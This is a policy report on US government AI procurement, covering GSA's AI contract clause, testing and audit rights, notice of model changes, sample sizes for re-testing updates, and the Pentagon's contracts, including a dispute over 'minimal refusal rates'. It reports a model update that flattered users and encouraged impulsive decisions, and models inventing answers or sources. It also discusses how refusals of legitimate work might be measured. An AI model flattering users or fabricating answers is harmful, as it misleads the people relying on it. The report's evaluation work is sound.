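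The government also owns the prompts, answers and logs that its use of the system generates, which it can use for the audits of past conversations described earlier. The June draft required vendors to support the export of "interaction history" in a standard machine-readable format. Agencies would need that export to see the conversations themselves, because the draft's audit logs had to track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". The logs could show that someone asked a question at 10:14 but not what the chatbot answered. The vendor must delete everything at the end of the contract unless the agency directs otherwise, so if the agency forgets to export its records first, it loses the evidence for any later appeal.

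These privacy terms may also hinder the vendor's own safety work. The June draft restricted the vendor's staff from viewing government data in normal operations. The trade group pointed out that GSA had not said whether staff could still review conversations for safety or accuracy, even at the government's request.

The March draft's most useful record for an evaluator was its account of intermediate steps. Where a system reasoned, retrieved documents or acted as an agent, it had to summarize the following:

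- the actions it took and the points at which it made a decision;
- which model handled the request, and why, if the product routes requests among several;
- how it found its information, with links to the sources and the relevant excerpts.

The last item would show whether a chatbot had consulted last year's income limits. The second matters because many products send easy questions to a cheaper model, and a tester who doesn't know this may attribute one model's errors to another. A summary is weaker evidence than a complete log because a reader can't tell what the summary leaves out. The June draft evidently kept some version of the duty, since the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement protested that integrators cannot compel "the level of intermediate-step disclosure" that GSA wanted.

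### What happens after a failed test

In the March and June drafts, the government could suspend use of a system until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues". Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) describes this as a right to suspend pending remediation. The final clause allows suspension "at any time", so an agency no longer has to show that anything is wrong. This helps if a test result is alarming but ambiguous. However, the suspension term no longer links suspension to a repair or specifies what the vendor must do to get the system back into service.

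The drafts also don't define what counts as a failure. Their testing terms refer to "material gaps" and "performance issues" without setting an error rate or a passing score. An agency that relies only on GSA's clause could have as much trouble holding a vendor to account as Project Maven did, so it needs to set its own thresholds in the order.

The financial penalty only ever applied when an agency terminated a contract because the vendor had not complied with the "unbiased AI principles", GSA's version of the truthfulness and neutrality requirements in the president's executive order. It did not cover termination over security or slow service. Under the March draft, the vendor had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs. In June GSA added a written notice, a chance to fix the problem and a cap on the costs, but left each contracting officer to set the cap's percentage. The Coalition for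 Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that bidders could not price the risk without knowing the percentage, and asked for a standard figure and a fixed period for repairs, such as 30 or 60 days. ACT (2026), another trade association, also wanted a defined period. GSA settled on a cap of 25 percent of the affected order, so on a $2 million order the vendor would owe at most $500,000.

### Which purchases and companies the clause covers

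The March draft applied to every kind of AI. Since June the clause has covered only language models, which leaves out much of the AI that GAO found agencies buying, including face matching at airports and FEMA's image analysis of storm damage. The clause would cover a product like FEMA's generative AI planning tool if an agency bought it through GSA today.

GSA's June draft exempted language models "embedded in a common commercial product", such as a word processor, and models incidental to the purchase. The trade group wanted a wider exemption for AI features in commercial products generally. BSA, a software industry association, suggested applying the clause only to model developers and companies that build custom systems. BSA would also have excluded search tools and knowledge bases, where the benefits chatbot is most likely to go wrong.

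According to Wiley, GSA's final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that use a language model, if the model is a material feature. The clause is automatically removed from a contract if the vendor uses AI only on its internal systems. The support chatbot that GSA accepted as a free extra with its maintenance software would be a borderline case. GSA's staff used it, but a vendor could argue that it is not a material feature of software for tracking repairs.

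The hardest dispute was over who must comply when several companies supply one product. The June draft divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers. It required the main contractor either to pass specific duties down to each supplier or to get a signed statement from each that it had met the requirements. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that the big AI companies offer standard terms, refuse to negotiate them and do not sign statements for individual contracts. It asked GSA either to accept published security certificates or to negotiate directly with the leading developers and give contractors a list of approved ones. Direct negotiation would also help evaluators, because GSA has far more bargaining power than any one integrator and could obtain test access to each model once on behalf of all agencies.

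Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles" among their major concerns, and reports that Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, a chipmaker that also releases open models, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's narrower license and its protection for contractors' intellectual property, but called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, and may not know that a contractor is using them for the government.

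GSA largely accepted this argument. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for the whole clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The change is fair to a developer that has only published a model for download, but it leaves a gap for testers. If an integrator downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles government data and so has no duties to the agency under the clause, even if it is the only company that knows how the model was trained.

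GSA made a similar concession on foreign AI. The March draft had banned it outright, including any component that a foreign company developed. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the June draft replaced the ban with criteria covering who controls the model and whether a foreign government could compel disclosure. In the final clause, contractors need not pass these requirements down to the developers of fully open models, who publish the code and training data along with the weights. The exemption doesn't cover models with only their weights published. It therefore favors the models that evaluators can examine most thoroughly.

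The March draft also limited what the parties could renegotiate in an individual order. They could agree to change the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, data export and model changes, but the provision did not cover the paragraphs on documentation and evaluation. A vendor therefore could not use it to offer a small agency a discount for giving up its testing right, although it could bargain over the export of conversation records or the period in which the agency can try a successor model. An agency that wanted stronger testing terms would have had to add them as a separate requirement.

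### The dispute over "unsolicited ideological content"

The March draft allowed the government to test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". It also barred systems from favoring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center submitted joint comments in April, which EFF published as *GSAR 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In the summer they wrote again with the civil rights group Upturn and named the "unbiased AI principles" as a key concern.

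Vendors objected to the principles for practical reasons. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that no existing language model can guarantee truthful answers, and that there is no objective test for "neutral, nonpartisan". It also pointed out that a model's slant comes largely from its training, so an integrator could follow every configuration instruction and still be liable. It asked for objective criteria or an established evaluation method.

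GSA dropped the reference to diversity in June and most of the principles in the final version. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and must ensure that it indicates uncertainty where reliable information is lacking. Procurement specialist Jessica Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), but noted that GSA was limited in how much it could change while the executive order remains in force. Contractors must still document on request how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them.

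The government also keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", in the same words as the March draft, which did not define the phrase. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she wants the government to test for bias but does not know what the phrase means, and fears that officials could use it to reject a company over content they dislike. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries thought that an official could also use the new accuracy standard to pressure a vendor, but that the pared-back clause leaves less room for "political weaponization". GSA responded that it had been "highly collaborative" and that the revision clarifies definitions and contractors' obligations.

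The difficulty comes partly from combining this test with terms that work well for other purposes. Keeping the questions secret is sensible when everyone agrees on the right answer, as with an appeal deadline, but when the standard is disputed, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether officials are applying it fairly. Suppose a chatbot explains a housing benefit and adds, unasked, that the eligibility rules have historically disadvantaged some groups. One official might score this as ideology and another as relevant context. Under the final clause, the agency could suspend the chatbot without giving a reason, and the vendor's safest response would be to guess what the current administration wants to hear. GSA could reduce this danger by publishing its definition, scoring rules and some sample questions while keeping the live questions secret.

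### What an evaluator still lacks

The clause binds a company only once it has a contract, so it gives an agency no right to test a bidder's product. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to test before they buy, but to do so they have to make access a condition of bidding. Catalog purchases may be a partial exception. A company in the catalog already has a contract with GSA, so an agency considering an order could argue that the testing right already applies. That argument would be easier to make for a product that another agency already uses, because the March wording refers to systems "as deployed".

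GSA's drafts also do not name outside testers. The March license let the government "allow authorized Government personnel and contractors" to use the system, which would have covered a laboratory that an agency hired. But that wording was part of a broad license for "any lawful Government purpose", which GSA cut back in June. An agency that wants a university or a testing firm to run the tests should name it, or at least the category, in the order. The order should also specify who pays for the queries, because many developers charge by volume and the March draft did not exempt tests.

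Running benchmarks is black-box testing, and the March draft left ownership of the underlying models with the vendor, so an agency has to get white-box access some other way. It can examine an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone's permission, but it still needs the vendor to confirm that the service runs the same weights with the same modifications.

Vought's memorandum protects only internal disclosure of test results, but GSA's clause gives the government a stronger basis for publishing them. The clause makes the government the owner of the model's outputs, and the March draft also gave it ownership of the benchmarks. That draft barred the government from releasing a vendor's confidential documents without a specific legal requirement, but did not restrict release of the government's own findings. A vendor that tried to forbid publication through its standard license would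 have to explain why the license doesn't conflict with the clause. None of this expressly gives the government a right to publish, so a cautious agency lawyer might still advise against it. A sentence in the order granting that right would remove the doubt.

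## Notice and testing time when a vendor changes or retires a model

If the developer replaces the model behind the benefits chatbot, the agency's earlier test results no longer apply, even if the integrator's instructions stay the same. Retraining changes answers on many subjects at once, and some get worse. A new model can answer more questions correctly overall but give the wrong appeal deadline when the old model gave the right one. The integrator also wrote its instructions and tuned its filter to suit the old model, so a better model may still work worse in the same product.

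### Changes without a new name

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began rolling it back three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

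OpenAI had tested the update and still missed the problem, which is a good reason for buyers to run their own tests. A benefits agency might keep a set of 200 questions in which a claimant confidently states a wrong belief about eligibility, and count how often the chatbot agrees. That test could have caught the fault, but only if the agency knew the model had been updated.

Researchers can detect some undisclosed model changes without access to a vendor's systems. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts repeatedly to two services and test statistically whether the answers could plausibly come from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt, their test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting the alterations they tried. They also checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and found that 11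 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

A buyer of a closed model has no published weights to compare against, so it has to save a large set of answers while it knows which version it is using. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which asks the model for a single word or word fragment and records the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices. This method can detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the vendor reveals those probabilities, and some don't.

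These methods detect changes but don't show whether they matter. An agency could run one of the methods every night and repeat its full tests whenever that method detects a change. Its contract would need to permit the repeated queries and oblige the vendor to explain what it changed.

### What GSA's clause promises

GSA's standard AI clause covers model changes and the testing right in separate paragraphs. The table separates four rights that contracts often group together as "notice".

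| Right | What it lets an agency do | GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change | Book graders, prepare tests, arrange a substitute | 30 days for planned material changes in the June draft |
| A period with both versions | Put the same questions to each | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones |
| Notice after a change | Look for harm that has already happened | Seven days after the contractor identifies a harmful change |
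| Refusal | Keep the version it tested | None in the March draft; the final clause allows suspension |

The second row is the most useful to an evaluator. GSA's March draft required "comprehensive concurrent access to any successor model (and all associated documentation)" before the contractor discontinued or replaced a model in use. Zava (2026) reports in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final clause keeps both periods and the "reasonable efforts" qualifier, and warns buyers not to treat it as a guarantee. A contractor that tried and failed to keep the old version running for 30 days may still have met its duty.

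The March draft did not define "major version," "minor version" or "successor." A vendor could therefore halve the testing time by its choice of version number. It could also avoid testing altogether. OpenAI treated its April 2025 update as the same GPT-4o, and a contractor that did likewise could argue that it had not replaced the model and did not have to provide a testing period. An agency can close this gap in its order by counting any change to the weights, instructions or filters as a new version.

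The order should also state when the period begins. Zava recommends asking which interface the buyer can call while the old model is still available. For the benefits agency, the 30 days should start when it can question the new model inside the configured chatbot, with the search tool and filter attached. The final clause helps because, by Zava's account, the government's testing right covers the system as deployed, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the testing tools.

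The seven-day notice has a different trigger, which Will quotes as a "material change that materially increases" output bias, weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of the answers. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects the contractor found. This would give an agency's testers a good starting point, since they would learn what the contractor had measured and could test what it had not.

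But the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, not when it makes it. A contractor that never tests its updates may never identify a harmful one. If OpenAI had owed this notice in 2025 and had identified the problem on April 28, the day it began the rollback, it could have waited until May 5 to tell the agency. By then the agency could no longer have tested the faulty version, though it could still have searched its logs for claimants who received bad advice between April 25 and the end of the rollback.

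Neither kind of notice lets the agency refuse the change. If the successor fails its tests, the agency can suspend the chatbot and send claimants back to the telephone queue. Suspension is tolerable for a chatbot but much harder for a system that processes claims. The rollback term that Vought recommends comes closer to a right to refuse, but the vendor can honor it only while the old version is still running. A contract could require the vendor to keep the old version available for a further 90 days after a documented failure, or let the agency end the contract without penalty.

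### When someone else controls the retirement

The benefits agency's integrator cannot decide how long the developer keeps a model in service, so the contractor has lighter duties under the final clause when a third-party provider controls the retirement. According to Zava, the contractor must then tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the provider, and make best efforts to give access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. The best-efforts duty comes with no minimum number of days, although "best efforts" sounds stricter than "reasonable efforts".

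A recent retirement shows how little time an agency could have to test a replacement. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. If the benefits chatbot had run on the old model, an integrator that used its full five business days would have told the agency on October 7, leaving 54 days. The agency could have tried Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the chatbot's instructions and filter almost immediately. But if the integrator had then spent six weeks adjusting them, the agency would have had 12 days, including Thanksgiving, to test the finished product.

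The integrator legitimately needs time to prepare, so the contract has to divide the developer's notice period between the integrator and the agency. The agency could ask for a copy of the developer's notice when it arrives, as Zava suggests, and for a date by which the integrator will deliver the configured successor. Testing tools can be retired too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and programming interface, which customers use to run tests, to shut down on the same day in November. An agency that had built its question set there would have had to rebuild its testing arrangements at about the time it needed them.

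The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had asked GSA for a broader safe harbor, which would have excused a contractor from any breach of the clause caused by a model provider's refusal to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. That would be fair to a small integrator, but it would also reward an integrator for choosing an uncooperative developer. GSA's narrower concession on retirements still gives the integrator a deadline for passing on news of a retirement. A bidder that has already secured a longer notice period from its developer deserves credit when the agency compares bids.

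Sometimes the developer doesn't control when a model is withdrawn either. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. No published retirement schedule applied, and a promise of reasonable efforts cannot require a company to disobey its own government. An agency can prepare for this only by testing a substitute in advance, preferably from another developer, and keeping those results up to date.

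The agency should also test a model when it returns to service. If the model has been offline for 19 days, the agency can't assume that the developer restored exactly the same weights and safeguards. It should ask for written confirmation of the version and rerun a sample of its old questions before claimants use the model again.

### Developers' own retirement and pinning policies

Without a negotiated term, the agency depends on the developer's published policy, which the developer can revise. In 2025 the main companies differed in how much notice and control they offered.

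- **Anthropic** promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. It put a date in the name of each version and undertook not to change the model behind a dated name.
- **OpenAI** also offered dated versions through its programming interface, alongside undated names that it could point at a newer version. It gave developers three months' notice before it removed the preview of GPT-4.5.
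- **Google** advised most customers to use a specific stable version of its Gemini models. For those who chose the "latest" label instead, it promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind it.
- **Microsoft**, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, let customers choose whether to move when a new version became the default, move only when the old one expired, or never move automatically. For customers who chose never to move, the service stopped working when the old version retired.

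All four let a careful customer choose a version but not keep it indefinitely, so pinning a version only postpones the decision until the retirement date. Pinning also depends on the name the integrator enters in its software, because an undated or "latest" label can expose the agency to changes that a dated one would prevent. A contract should therefore require the integrator to use a dated version wherever the developer offers one, and to disclose its exact name. Sixty days' notice is enough for GSA's 30-day window if the integrator is quick, but two weeks' notice is slightly less than GSA's minimum for minor versions.

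A dated model name fixes the weights but not everything else that affects an answer. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described faults in its serving software that had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September of that year. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose, affecting 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Because the model's name and weights had not changed, version pinning would not have protected a customer from this fault, but regular testing of the production system might have detected it.

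### Whether the tests fit into 15 days

Suppose the old chatbot gives a wrong answer to 4 percent of claimants' questions and the agency wants to know whether the new one has risen to 6 percent. On a million questions a year, that would mean 20,000 more wrong answers. The agency wants an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise if it is real (the test's power), and accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. If it puts separate random samples of questions to each version, the standard formula for the number of questions per version is:

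n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94] ÷ (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen 5 and 80 percent. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two error rates. The divisor is the square of the difference that the agency wants to detect, so smaller differences require many more questions. Detecting a rise from 4 to 8 percent would take only about 550 questions per version.

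Two samples of 1,860 produce 3,720 answers. If a person who knows the benefit rules needs three minutes to grade each one, the grading takes 186 hours. Fifteen calendar days contain 10 or 11 working days. A person who can grade attentively for six hours a day can do 60 to 66 hours of grading in that time, so three people doing almost nothing else would just finish in 11 working days and fall slightly short in 10. They would have no time left to settle disagreements, investigate the errors or decide what to do. In 30 calendar days, two graders could finish in 16 working days and leave about a week for the decision.

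The agency can halve the work inside the window, to 93 hours, by grading the old version's answers before the window opens. It already has access to that version, so it can keep a graded set ready at all times. However, graders may become stricter or more lenient over the months, which would look like a change in the chatbot. The agency can detect this by mixing some old answers in with the new ones without telling the graders which are which.

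A paired test needs even fewer questions. The agency puts the same questions to both versions and looks only at those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose both versions fail on 3 percent of questions, the old one alone fails on another 1 percent, and the new one alone fails on another 3 percent. The overall failure rates are still 4 percent for the old version and 6 percent for the new one, but the agency needs only about 780 questions, because it no longer has to allow for one sample containing harder questions than the other by chance.

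| Design | Answers to grade during the window | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, both versions graded during the window | 3,720 | 186 |
| Separate samples, old version graded in advance | 1,860 | 93 |
| Same questions, both versions graded during the window | 1,560 | 78 |
| Same questions, old version graded in advance | 780 | 39 |

In the last design, one person could finish in seven working days. The saving from pairing depends on how much the two versions' errors overlap, which the agency cannot know beforehand. If the errors are unrelated, pairing saves nothing and the agency again needs about 1,860 questions. Chatbots also vary in their answers to the same question, which adds disagreements that the update did not cause. A sensible plan is to grade an initial batch of pairs, use it to estimate the overlap, and then set the final number of questions.

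These figures also cover only the average claimant. If the agency wants the same confidence about answers to Spanish speakers, it needs a sample of the same size from them. Software can score questions with a single correct answer, such as the number of days allowed for an appeal, while people grade the rest. Even so, 15 days is realistic only for an agency that has its questions, graders and scoring rules ready before the vendor's notice arrives.

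### Why vendors resist long notice periods

The June draft of GSA's clause required written notice to the contracting officer at least 30 days before any planned material change. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that vendors update cloud and AI services continuously. It argued that having to write to each contracting officer about each material change would effectively force vendors to build a separate product for the government. Neither Will nor Zava mentions the 30-day term in the final clause, so an agency that wants to rely on it should check that its contract includes it.

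BSA's more serious objection concerns security. A vendor that discovers a vulnerability often has to repair it immediately, and a 30-day wait would leave government systems exposed. The draft referred to *planned* changes, so a vendor could have argued that it didn't cover emergency repairs, but no vendor should have to rely on that argument during an attack. BSA asked GSA to exempt emergency security updates and require prompt notice afterward. That seems right, and it would hinder evaluators little, because many security repairs change the software around the model without affecting its answers. If a repair tightens a filter and might block legitimate questions, the agency can test it afterward.

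BSA also wanted GSA to exclude "routine feature updates, performance improvements, and commercially available configuration changes" from the definition of a material change. This is harder to accept because nearly every vendor believes that nearly every update is an improvement, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update. If the vendor decides whether notice is due, the buyer will hear least about the changes whose faults the vendor has overlooked. BSA's proposal to give notice through ordinary release notes is more reasonable, provided the notes name the version and appear before the change. A small agency could subscribe to them at no cost to the vendor.

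Old models are also expensive to keep. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Every customer that refuses an update adds to both, and the hardware that serves an old model to a few agencies could serve a new one to many more people. Some customers also want new models quickly, including the Pentagon, which has set a deadline for adopting them. A vendor could reasonably charge to keep the old version available longer, and the agency would then have to decide whether the extra weeks of testing were worth the price. That decision is easier if bidders quote the price before the award.

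## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

In 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build military prototypes. It contracted directly with the developers and used other transaction agreements, which leave nearly every term open to negotiation. Few public buyers have been in a better position to ask for testing rights. Some of the terms the department obtained are now public because the news outlet The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act.

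### The 2025 agreements and the released documents

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award first, in June 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). On July 14, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced all four awards, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend, and it may commit far less. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement at just under $2 million and shows that the department extended it from June 2026 to June 2027. A small first commitment lets a buyer test what it receives before ordering more.

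The government released more than 400 pages of original agreements and later amendments, with heavy redactions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Sam Biddle's September 2026 article in The Intercept, describes them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit, has posted the documents. Only one, concerning OpenAI, covers use on classified networks. When Biddle's article appeared, the government had not yet produced the equivalent documents for the other companies.

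| Subject | Released text, as The Intercept reports it | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A deliverable headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models"; the government redacted the text under it in the February 27, 2026 version | Who designs, runs and judges the tests |
| Risk forecasting | All four companies hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" | The failures that the companies found in their own tests |
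| Performance | Briefings on "frontier AI model performance" | Full results, and a way to repeat the tests |
| Test data | The department may give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" | A second set of questions that the companies have not seen |
| Models and delivery | Access to each company's best language models, with "iterative refinement"; the government redacted the deliverables that it added later | Version names and notice of changes |
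| Oversight | A "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February 27 amendment, redacted in full; no such section in the released Google and xAI documents | The section itself |

The Intercept mentions no terms on red-teaming, version pinning or notice of model changes. The redacted passages could contain such terms, so their absence from the public text doesn't prove that the department failed to get them.

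The forecasting exercises concern dangers that "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" might bring. Developers are well placed to run them, since they know what their next model can do months before a customer does. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and focus on risks that make the companies look good, such as an AI arms race. She called letting them judge their own products a conflict of interest, and wants independent assessment. A forecast could still be useful to independent testers if it were specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the department could check a prediction that the next model will invent a source in fewer than 2 percent of intelligence summaries.

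A company can't build a good tool for planning supply routes without seeing typical supply problems, and a shared benchmark dataset describes them precisely. But companies could also train for a test they have seen, so the department would need to keep back a second dataset of similar difficulty. Vought's rule on hidden test data doesn't require this for the Pentagon's classified networks, because his memorandum exempts national security systems.

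The department has said little about how it tested the four companies' models before it signed. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defense official answered questions about this by promising to assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models during the prototyping. That is a fair answer for an experiment, since the usual reason for a prototype is to find out whether something works. Khlaaf replied that even experiments carry risk, since outsiders might extract military data from a model the department had trained on it. But according to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis of the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

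Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model has to come partly from the companies' own test results and partly from "the government's ability to do this themselves". He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, because the government could then do "a lot more". An Anthropic official said, "we do not share our model weights." Google, OpenAI and xAI did not respond.

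### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One released document, version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement, comes close to setting a performance standard. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". The definition appears under the testing deliverable, so OpenAI would have had to test and refine models that seldom refuse military requests.

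Whether OpenAI ever agreed to this is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives each side's account:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received bears a draft marking. A separate paper, which both parties signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version numbered P00003.
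- OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company "never agreed" to the phrase. By his account the department proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it and the department took it out.
- The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said that it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date.
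- A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The word "active" does not rule out an earlier contract that contained the phrase, but both parties now deny it, and a clerical mix-up between two files with the same number is plausible. The signed P00003 would settle the question. Nobody disputes that the department wanted the term, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. The February 27 agreement, which allowed use on classified networks, kept the heading about testing mission models, but whatever replaced the definition is redacted.

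### How a buyer could measure refusals

Because "minimal" sets no numerical limit, a contract with this wording would leave both sides unsure whether the company had complied. Even if the parties agreed on a refusal rate below 1 percent, they would have to decide what counts as a refusal. A flat "I can't help with that" plainly counts. But without written rules, graders will disagree about cases where a model answers half of a request, buries the answer in warnings or replies vaguely to a precise question. The parties also have to decide whether an answer that a filter blocks counts as a refusal by the model.

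The choice of requests affects the measured refusal rate even more. If a model refuses 0.2 percent of logistics requests and 20 percent of targeting requests, the same model has an overall refusal rate of about 2.2 percent on a test that is 90 percent logistics and 10 percent targeting, but 10.1 percent on a test split evenly between the two. A buyer therefore has to specify the mix in the contract, preferably based on records of real use, or set a separate limit for each type of work.

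The size of the test also matters. If testers put 1,000 requests to the model, they can be 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate is below 1 percent only if they see four refusals or fewer. A model that refuses one request in 200, half the permitted rate, would still fail such a test 56 percent of the time by chance. With 5,000 requests, the testers could allow 38 refusals and the same model would pass about 99 times in 100, so the vendor also has good reason to want the larger test.

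A model can achieve a refusal rate of zero by agreeing to everything, including requests it should refuse. The military is bound by law, so a model should refuse, for example, to help track an American's movements without legal authority. The department would need a second set of requests that its lawyers have judged unlawful, and would count every answer to them as a failure. It would also have to check the quality of the answers in the first set, because an invented grid reference is worse than a refusal, and training that discourages refusals may encourage a model to make up answers when it lacks the information.

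Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Testing a model on these two sets could show whether she is right, because it would distinguish a model that no longer refuses legitimate work from one that no longer refuses anything. The testers would need security clearances, since realistic military requests are often secret. If the model ran on the vendor's cloud, they would also have to accept that their questions pass through the vendor's systems.

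### The January 2026 strategy and the break with Anthropic

The wish for fewer refusals fits the strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set out a few weeks earlier. The department issued three memoranda on January 9, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy memo, quoted in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

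In the memo, Hegseth also said he wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made that speed a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Security approval, installation on military networks and any testing must all fit within those 30 days. If approval and installation take three weeks, testers have nine days, about a third of the 20 business days in the European code of practice. Hegseth accepted this tradeoff, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the 30 days start at public release, so a contract that gave the department's testers a model some weeks earlier would add testing time without missing the deadline.

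Anthropic was willing to work on classified networks, but it refused to sign a follow-up agreement that lacked bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In August, a California judge, Rita Lin, found unlawful retaliation in the first case (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude, Anthropic's model, from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).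 Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The litigation bears on testing because the government based part of its case on how hard AI models are to understand. Its lawyers argued that the models' opacity and rapid development, together with a breakdown of trust, justified the designation, according to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at a hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable". Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model thoroughly, but it applies to every supplier. Lin noted that the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude after deployment.

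The remaining concern was distrust of the company, which testing can only partly relieve. Katsas wrote in the September opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorized. If Anthropic could not access a deployed copy, this fear makes most sense for later versions. Tests of the current model cannot show what the company will decide to build in the future, but a buyer can partly address the fear by testing each new version before accepting it and keeping the old one until the new one passes.

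The ruling may also make vendors less candid with evaluators. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, explains that the statute covers those who "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its operation. The majority read these words neutrally, making a supplier's motive irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that this makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable. For example, a vendor might give notice that it has tightened a filter and that some targeting requests will now fail. Testers would want that notice, but on the majority's reading it might also be evidence against the vendor, whose lawyers may advise vaguer wording. A contract could reduce this danger by providing that the department will not treat a disclosed change as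 grounds for exclusion while the two sides are resolving it.

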